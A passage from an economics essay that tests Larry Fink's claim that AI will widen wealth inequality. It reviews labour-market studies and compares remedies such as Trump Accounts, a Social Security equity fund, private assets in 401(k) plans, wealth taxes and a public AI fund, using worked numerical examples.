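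The Federal Reserve's figures fit this explanation. Since 2019 the wealth of the richest 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But the households in the top 0.1% change over time. People join when their start-ups succeed and drop out when their companies collapse, so the group's growth overstates what a typical member gained.

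Lost or lower wages would also widen the gap, since a family that loses a salary stops saving and may have to sell what it owns. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such losses in records from the payroll company ADP. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

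These occupations include software development, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. The researchers compared workers within the same firms to rule out such causes, but could not rule them out completely. If AI is responsible, the first to lose are young people who have had little time to save.

### Narrower pay gaps and wider wealth gaps

AI could also make pay more equal. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the researchers compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%, while the best agents became only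 slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

The likely reason is that the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else. If employers pay for output, this should narrow pay differences within the job. But the study measured productivity rather than wages, and followed people who kept their jobs. A company might also hire fewer beginners if they become 30% more productive.

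For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time. Only 3% to 7% of that gain showed up as higher pay, and the effect on earnings was too small to distinguish from zero.

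So workers had neither lost nor gained much from AI. If their employers kept the rest of the benefit, that would support Fink's argument, although some workers may have used the time they saved to work less hard. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could finish tasks that take a skilled person a day, so they are weak evidence about the effects of current systems.

The study most relevant to Fink's letter is *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli. They used British household data and a model in which companies decide which tasks to give to AI. Earlier automation mostly replaced lower- and middle-paid work, which widened both wage and wealth gaps. In the model, AI could narrow the wage gap by displacing some highly paid professionals, because it can do many of their tasks.

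The wealth gap, by contrast, widened in the model, because well-paid professionals also own more assets and AI raises the return on those assets. Companies also gain more from automating expensive work, so they adopt AI faster, which raises returns further. For example, a lawyer might earn $200,000 and have $2 million invested, while a cook earns $35,000 and has no investments. If AI cuts the lawyer's pay by 10% and raises the yearly return on her investments by two percentage points, she loses $20,000 in pay but gains $40,000 from her investments. Her pay falls from 5.7 to 5.1 times the cook's, but she has $20,000 more to save each year, while the cook has nothing extra.

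The result depends on whether AI mostly replaces professionals or makes them more productive. If it makes them more productive, wage gaps could widen too. Bove (2026), in *Billionaire Larry Fink says you're wrong*, reports that jobs requiring AI skills can pay up to 43% more than similar jobs, which suggests this could happen.

Recent American data show the same combination of narrower income gaps and wider wealth gaps, though not necessarily for the same reasons. Median family income rose 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while average income fell 6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Lower-income families gained a little and higher-income families lost, so income inequality decreased slightly, yet the richest 1% later reached a record share of wealth. High incomes probably fell partly because the 2022 survey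 covered income from 2021, an exceptionally good year for selling shares at a profit.

Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in wealth inequality mainly to three years of strong stock market gains. Innes McFee, the chief executive of the consultancy Oxford Economics, told *Fortune* that AI had raised American wealth by 7% and that almost all of this had gone to high earners. A 7% gain would be roughly $12 trillion. The size of the gain is less certain than its distribution, because any estimate depends on how much of the rise in share prices one credits to AI. McFee thinks AI could eventually reduce wealth inequality, but probably not before 2035.

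### Do the gains go to customers instead?

Fink assumes that much of the value of a new technology goes to companies and their owners, but the best-known estimate of their share is very small. The economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers got nearly all the rest, mainly through lower prices.

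AI may be following the same pattern. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans would want an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, while AI companies' revenue from these products in the United States was about $7 billion in 2024. If a free chatbot were worth $98 a month to everyone, that benefit would also be larger relative to a poor family's income than to a rich family's.

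This is a good reason to expect that AI will raise living standards for many people besides shareholders, but it does not refute the claim about wealth. A small percentage of a very large value can still be an enormous fortune, and a family cannot save a free chatbot for retirement or borrow against it. According to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), households' shares gained $10.31 trillion in 2025, more than 100 times the estimated yearly benefit to users. The two figures are not directly comparable, because share prices reflect profits that investors expect over decades, and only some of the gain was due to AI. Still, the comparison shows how the wealth gap could widen while nearly everyone benefits.

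Competition might also remove the profits shareholders expect. Model developers are already cutting prices, and OpenAI is still making large losses. Fink's "owners of models" have therefore earned little from operating profits so far. They have become rich because other investors expect large profits later.

However, many of the customers who benefit from cheap AI are companies. If the imaginary insurer's AI bill falls from $10 million to $2 million, its owners gain another $8 million a year unless rival insurers force it to lower its premiums. Competition among AI developers moves the gains from the developers' shareholders to the shareholders of the companies that use AI. Households without shares benefit only if those companies also compete hard, as they do in some industries. Where compute is scarce, though, suppliers such as Oracle have recently been able to raise prices.

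### If AI shares fall

A collapse in AI shares would reduce measured inequality, since rich households own most of them. This happened on a small scale in the first quarter of 2026, when the net worth of the richest 1% fell from $55.36 trillion to $55.03 trillion, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. The shares and funds of the richest 0.1% lost about $350 billion in value, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*.

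A larger fall in share prices shows why nobody should welcome this kind of equality. Suppose households have $200 trillion, including $70 trillion in shares. The richest 1% have $65 trillion, including half of the shares, and the poorest half have $4.6 trillion, including 1% of the shares. Share prices then fall by 40%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of the richest 1% | $65 trillion | $51 trillion |
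| Their share of all wealth | 32.5% | 29.7% |
| Wealth of the bottom half | $4.6 trillion | $4.3 trillion |
| Their share of all wealth | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The bottom half's share of wealth rises even though its members have lost $280 billion, so the objection is correct about the measurement. It also applies in reverse. When the richest 1% reached a record share in 2026, part of the increase came from higher stock prices, which could fall again, and poorer households had not necessarily lost anything. Wages, savings and debts are better measures of how those households are doing than their share of total wealth.

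A stock market slump can also leave poor households with a smaller share of wealth if house prices fall too. After the housing crash, the bottom half's share of wealth fell to less than 1%, because most of its wealth was in mortgaged homes. This happened even though stocks dropped from 31.4% of households' financial assets in 2007 to 20.9% in 2008, which should have narrowed the gap. A family with a $200,000 house and a $180,000 mortgage loses all its equity if the price falls by 10%. An AI slump that put many people out of work could have a similar effect, because families that cannot pay their mortgages have to sell, which lowers the value of their neighbors' homes.

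## Whether wider share ownership would narrow the gap

Fink wants to narrow the wealth gap by bringing more people into the capital markets. A rising market doesn't narrow the gap by itself. If one household owns $1 million of shares and another owns $20,000, and share prices double, they have $2 million and $40,000. Relative inequality is unchanged, because the first household still has 50 times as much as the second, but the difference between them has doubled from $980,000 to $1.96 million.

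If the second household had received another $20,000 of shares before the rise, the ratio would have fallen to 25, but the gap would still have grown to $1.92 million. The household would have needed an extra $490,000 of shares to keep the gap from growing. No plausible program gives away that much, so the ratio is a fairer test of Fink's remedies.

The bottom half of American households own about 1% of the roughly $70 trillion in shares that households hold. Raising their portion to 10% would cost $6.3 trillion, or about $95,000 for each of those households.

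### Emergency savings

Fink accepts the objection that many people have nothing to invest, and puts emergency savings first. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 allows employers to offer emergency savings accounts linked to retirement plans, but does not require them to do so. Workers with these accounts can save up to $2,500, adjusted for inflation, and withdraw it without a penalty.

Emergency savings accounts are meant to protect long-term savings. A 35-year-old who takes $2,000 out of a 401(k) to repair a car gives up about $15,000 at age 65, if the money would have earned 7% a year. Fink cites BlackRock research showing that workers with emergency savings were over 70% more likely to contribute to a retirement plan. But workers with money to spare find it easier to do both, so emergency savings may not be the cause. The accounts can help families keep the shares they have, but don't give them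 money to buy more.

### Accounts opened at birth

Trump Accounts, which Congress created in July 2025, give children some money to invest. The government puts in $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and others can add up to $5,000 a year, according to Trump Accounts' *The American Dream Starts Now*. The money goes into index funds of mainly US companies. *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (Almazora, 2026) explains that children generally cannot withdraw the money until the year they turn 18, when the account becomes an ordinary retirement account.

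At 7% a year, $1,000 invested at birth becomes about $3,400 at age 18. With inflation of 2.4%, that would buy what $2,200 buys today. Trump said the children would be "quite rich" by then, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026).

That could be true of children whose parents add the maximum every year. Almazora cites a projection by the brokerage Schwab that such an account could reach about $191,000 by age 18 at 6% growth. At the same rate, the $1,000 alone would grow to about $2,850, so one child could have 67 times as much as another who received the same government deposit. Rich parents would probably have invested much of that money anyway, but the accounts add a tax advantage that is worth more to families who contribute more.

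At first, parents had to sign their children up for Trump Accounts. In June, families earning $200,000 or more held 14% of the accounts but made up only about 5% of households with children. On October 1 the Treasury finished opening accounts automatically for more than 60 million other children (Gayed, 2026, *The Treasury Just Opened 60 Million Investment Accounts in One Day*). But a parent must still claim the account and separately request the $1,000. By early December, about 1.7 million children had received it, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a *Wall Street Journal* calculation reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026).

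The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) reports that the accounts held more than $9 billion on December 1. Families and friends had contributed just over $1 billion of that, and the Treasury had deposited about $1.7 billion. Most of the rest probably came from the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, who pledged $6.25 billion to give $250 each to children born before 2025 in ZIP codes where the median income is $150,000 or less. Their gift is better targeted than the government's because it excludes the richest areas. The average balance in the 27 million accounts that hold money is about $330.

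The best evidence on such accounts comes from an experiment in Oklahoma. In 2007 researchers gave an account with $1,000 to about half of some 2,700 newborns, chosen at random. The mothers of these children later reported fewer symptoms of depression than the other mothers and had higher hopes for their children's education. At age four, the poorer children with accounts showed better social and emotional development than similar children without them. Few families added their own money.

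Fink writes that early accounts make people more likely to earn an advanced degree, start a business and own a home. The Oklahoma children turned 18 only in 2025, so the experiment cannot yet confirm this. Britain's experience suggests that some of them may never use the money. The British government opened accounts for children born between 2002 and early 2011, usually with £250 or more. By autumn 2024, more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed theirs, and the average unclaimed account held about £2,200.

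A much larger deposit, weighted toward poor families, could narrow the gap substantially. In 2020, the economist Naomi Zewde simulated such a program, with deposits of up to about $50,000 for the poorest children. The typical young white adult had about 16 times as much wealth as the typical young Black adult, and the simulated program reduced that ratio to 1.4.

### A fund for Social Security

Fink's most ambitious idea concerns Social Security, the public pension system. From late 2032, its trust fund will be able to pay only 78% of promised benefits, according to *Cassidy, Durbin, Tillis, Kaine, Cornyn, King, Armstrong Introduce Bipartisan Proposal* (2026), from Senator Bill Cassidy's office. The average recipient would lose about $450 a month.

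Cassidy, a Republican, and the Democratic senator Tim Kaine want the government to borrow $1.5 trillion, invest it in shares and other assets, and leave it to grow for 75 years. Meanwhile, the government would also borrow to keep paying full benefits. The fund would eventually repay the $1.5 trillion and as much of the other debt as it could.

Chen, Munnell and Aubry (2026), in *Can Equity Investments Help Social Security's Finances?*, tested whether the returns would cover the total borrowing, which they put at $26.6 trillion in present value (what the future sums are worth today). If shares earn 6.5% a year after inflation and the government pays 2.3% interest, the $1.5 trillion grows to $30.6 trillion in present value, enough to cover the borrowing. If shares earn 4%, it grows to only $5.2 trillion.

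Even the first result is less safe than it looks, because a few extremely good outcomes raise the average. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations in which returns varied from year to year. The fund fell short in 64% of them when returns averaged 6.5%, and in 83% when they averaged 4%. In the 6.5% case, the median outcome covered only 57% of the debt. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, calls the plan a "dangerous debt-funded gamble" in *A Sovereign Debt Fund Can’t Save Social Security*. It also warns that the government would become a major shareholder in private companies.

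The fund is not law. In 2025 The Hill reported that the senators had not released a bill's text. In July 2026 they and five colleagues introduced the PROMISE Act, which would set up a procedure for Congress to vote on Social Security reform but would not create the fund. Cassidy lost his primary in May, the Miami Herald reports, so the plan will soon lose its main Senate sponsor.

A family cannot sell its Social Security benefits or leave them to its children, so even a successful fund would not raise most families' measured wealth. But avoiding a cut of $5,400 a year would matter far more to a poor retiree than a Trump Account would. Chen and colleagues suggest a safer way to use shares. Congress would first close the shortfall, for example by raising payroll taxes by 3.82 percentage points, and then gradually move up to 40% of the trust fund into shares. In the middle outcome of their simulations,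 this plan kept the system solvent even with returns of 4%, if Congress acted immediately.

### Private assets and digital ledgers

Fink also wants 401(k) savers to own private assets such as infrastructure, private credit and private equity (stakes in companies not listed on the stock market). 401k Specialist's *Rise of AI Could Widen Wealth Gap Unless Investing Access Expands* (2026) quotes his view that these could "enhance retirement outcomes" as part of a target-date fund, which shifts from shares to bonds as the saver nears retirement.

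The law already allows this, but employers worry that workers will sue them if the investments do badly. In March the Labor Department proposed protecting employers who first consider six factors, including fees, valuation and how easily savers can get their money out. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on November 5, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026). The government does not appear to have published the rule by early December.

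Randall (2026) reports in *Private market allocations in 401(k) plans can lift retirement outcomes* that private equity raised retirement wealth by 13% in a model by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. But a review of research in *401(k) Plan Investments*, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found no consensus on whether private equity does better than public shares, or even on how to compare them. Even if the 13% is right, a household with $20,000 would gain $2,600 and one with $1 million would gain $130,000, so the richer household would still have 50 times as much, and people without a retirement plan would gain nothing.

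Tokenization means recording ownership on a digital ledger, which can make assets cheaper to trade and easier to divide into small pieces. Fink imagines a single digital wallet that holds cash, funds and small stakes in infrastructure. Under US law, a tokenized share is still a security, so the usual investor protections apply. In December 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed a three-year trial of tokenization by the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the records for most American shares.

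American brokers already sell fractions of a share for as little as a dollar, so tokenization would remove few obstacles to owning ordinary shares. It could matter more for private assets, which often have high minimum investments. Fink's own example of success, BlackRock's Indian joint venture JioBlackRock, attracted more than a million investors in less than a year without tokenization. India's digital payment system does not use a blockchain either.

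### More investors in Australia and Japan

Australian employers must pay 12% of most workers' wages into a retirement fund, up from about 3% in 1992. Ellis Connolly of the Reserve Bank of Australia found in 2007 that each dollar of compulsory contributions raised household wealth by 70 to 90 cents, because families cut their other saving only a little. But the Grattan Institute, an Australian research group, estimated in 2020 that workers paid for about 80% of each increase in compulsory contributions through slower wage growth.

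Regular contributions on this scale build a substantial stake. An American on the median full-time wage of about $1,200 a week would put in $7,500 a year, which would grow to about $710,000 in today's money over 40 years at 4% after inflation. At the same rate, a single $1,000 deposit at birth would be worth about $12,800 at age 65.

Almost every Australian worker now invests through a pension, but wealth has not become more equal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same wealth and 1 if one household has everything. Australia's rose from about 0.57 in 2003–04 to 0.61 in 2019–20. Rising house prices help explain the increase, and inequality might have risen further without the pensions, since contributions are based on pay, which is much more evenly spread than wealth.

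Fink credits NISA, Japan's tax-free investment account, with bringing nearly ten million new investors into the markets in three years. He also notes that the Nikkei share index rose from around 28,000 to over 50,000 after the government announced higher contribution limits. Someone who already owned ten million yen of Japanese shares gained about eight million from that rise, while someone who joined near the end gained little. The tax exemption is also worth most to people who can afford to use the whole lifetime allowance, which has been 18 million yen since 2024.

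NISA is good evidence that simpler rules and higher limits can persuade people to invest, but Fink gives no figures on inequality. His claim that the new savers helped push up Japanese shares is doubtful, because many of them bought funds that invest worldwide or in the United States and so benefited from growth in other countries.

### Fees, high prices and AI debt

BlackRock would earn fees from most of these remedies, but far more from some than from others. More than half of the $14 trillion it manages is linked to retirement, including over $600 billion in its LifePath target-date funds. If it moved a tenth of the LifePath money into private funds that charged one percentage point more, it would collect an extra $600 million a year. Funds in Trump Accounts may charge at most 0.1% a year, so the $9 billion in those accounts would earn all fund managers combined no more than $9 million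 a year. Fink's recommendation of private assets therefore deserves more suspicion than his praise for children's accounts. Savers in low-fee index funds keep nearly all of the return, whichever company manages the fund.

Another objection is that new savers may be buying at a bad time. Chen and colleagues compare long-term forecasts from five large investment firms. Fidelity expects shares to return 3.4% a year after inflation, and BlackRock, the most optimistic, expects 5.5%. Both forecasts are below the historical average of 6.9%. At those rates, $1,000 invested at birth would grow to between $1,830 and $2,620 in today's money by age 18.

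If share prices fall sharply, recent buyers lose money that the sellers have kept. The sellers are mostly richer households, since they own most of the shares. Bringing in new investors at the top of a boom could therefore widen the gap Fink wants to narrow.

The danger is smaller for people who buy gradually. A saver who put everything into the S&P 500 at the start of 2000 had lost about 9% ten years later, even with dividends. A saver who invested equal amounts each year gained about 5%, because they bought some of their shares after prices had fallen. A child's account has the further advantage that nobody can cash it in during a panic.

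The objection about AI debt connects Fink's two claims, since he is sure that one or two AI companies will go bankrupt and also wants ordinary savers to own private assets, which include loans to AI companies. Like the pension fund in the earlier example, an ordinary saver would lose far more on technology shares than on AI loans. On the same assumptions, someone with $20,000 in a target-date fund, 70% of it in shares and 10% in private credit, would lose almost $1,900 on the shares and $64 on the loans.

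An index fund owns the winners as well as the companies that fail, and the winners' gains can outweigh the losses. A few bankruptcies would therefore do little harm to a diversified saver, and Fink can predict them and recommend investing without contradicting himself. But a lender gets back at most its money and the agreed interest. A neocloud's lenders don't share the gain if the company triples in value, but they may lose part of their money if it fails. New savers who invested in AI loans would be exposed to the bankruptcies Fink expects and get little of the growth he is afraid they will miss.

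The risk also increases if the fund is badly diversified. If AI companies made up 60% of the private credit, the saver would lose $480 on the loans instead of $64. Fink expects private credit to supply much of the debt for the build-out, and retirement plans are a large new source of money for private credit. If banks and insurers took the best loans, workers could be left financing the riskier projects. There is no good evidence yet that this is happening, but it would be hard to detect, since GAO found that little is known even about how much private equity 401(k) plans hold.

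Private loans are also hard to value. Suppose a fund reports that its loans are worth $100 million, but they would sell for only $90 million. If investors with a fifth of the fund leave at the reported value, they take $20 million. The others are left with $70 million instead of their fair share of $72 million. Experienced investors are more likely to notice the problem and leave first. These are good reasons to limit private AI debt in retirement plans, but they don't apply to a broad index fund.

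### Taxes, a public fund and cash

The main alternatives take money or shares directly from wealthy people. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna proposed taxing billionaires' wealth at 5% a year and paying $3,000 to each person in households with incomes of up to $150,000.

In June Sanders also proposed a public fund. His bill would require the largest AI companies to give the fund half of their stock as a one-time tax, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in the country $1,000, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Trump has also expressed interest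 in public stakes in AI companies. Neither of Sanders's proposals had become law by early December.

The table shows what happens to the two households from the first example if each approach is applied and share prices then double. In the tax examples, the richer household pays 2% of its shares, or $20,000. The public fund takes a tenth of each household's shares, because $7 trillion is about a tenth of what American households own in shares. Each household gets an equal claim on the fund.

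| | Richer household | Poorer household | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | 50 | $1.96 million |
| $1,000 of shares for each household | $2,002,000 | $42,000 | 48 | $1.96 million |
| Private assets add 13% to both | $2,260,000 | $45,200 | 50 | $2.21 million |
| Tax, paid out as cash and spent | $1,960,000 | $40,000 | 49 | $1.92 million |
| Tax, paid out as shares | $1,960,000 | $80,000 | 25 | $1.88 million |
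| Public fund | $1,902,000 | $138,000 | 14 | $1.76 million |

The public fund narrows the ratio most because it takes shares in proportion to wealth and hands out claims equally. But the table leaves out any effect the fund would have on share prices. Investors would probably pay less for AI companies after the government took half of their stock, and developers that depend on new capital, such as OpenAI, would find it harder to raise it, which could make the bankruptcies Fink predicts more likely.

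Its dividend would also be hard to pay. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, while the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was $62 billion in the year to September. The fund would have to sell shares every year to make up the difference, or pay out much less until the companies earned more.

Sanders points to public funds in Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies differ greatly from the industries that pay for those funds. Norway and Alaska invest income from oil, which cannot move abroad. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making profits. A government whose citizens expected a yearly check from AI companies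 would have a reason to protect those companies.

A wealth tax avoids that conflict and can fund shares, cash or public services. Its main difficulty is valuing stakes in private companies. Founders of those companies may also have to sell shares to pay the tax. A tax on AI developers' profits would be simpler but would raise little while OpenAI is making large losses.

Giving people cash raises their measured wealth the least. In an experiment published in 2024, Alexander Bartik and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients spent more on housing, food and cars. Their savings grew slightly, but their debts grew too, so their net worth barely changed. Cash may still help a family without $500 for an emergency more than shares it cannot sell for 18 years, for example by paying for a working car.
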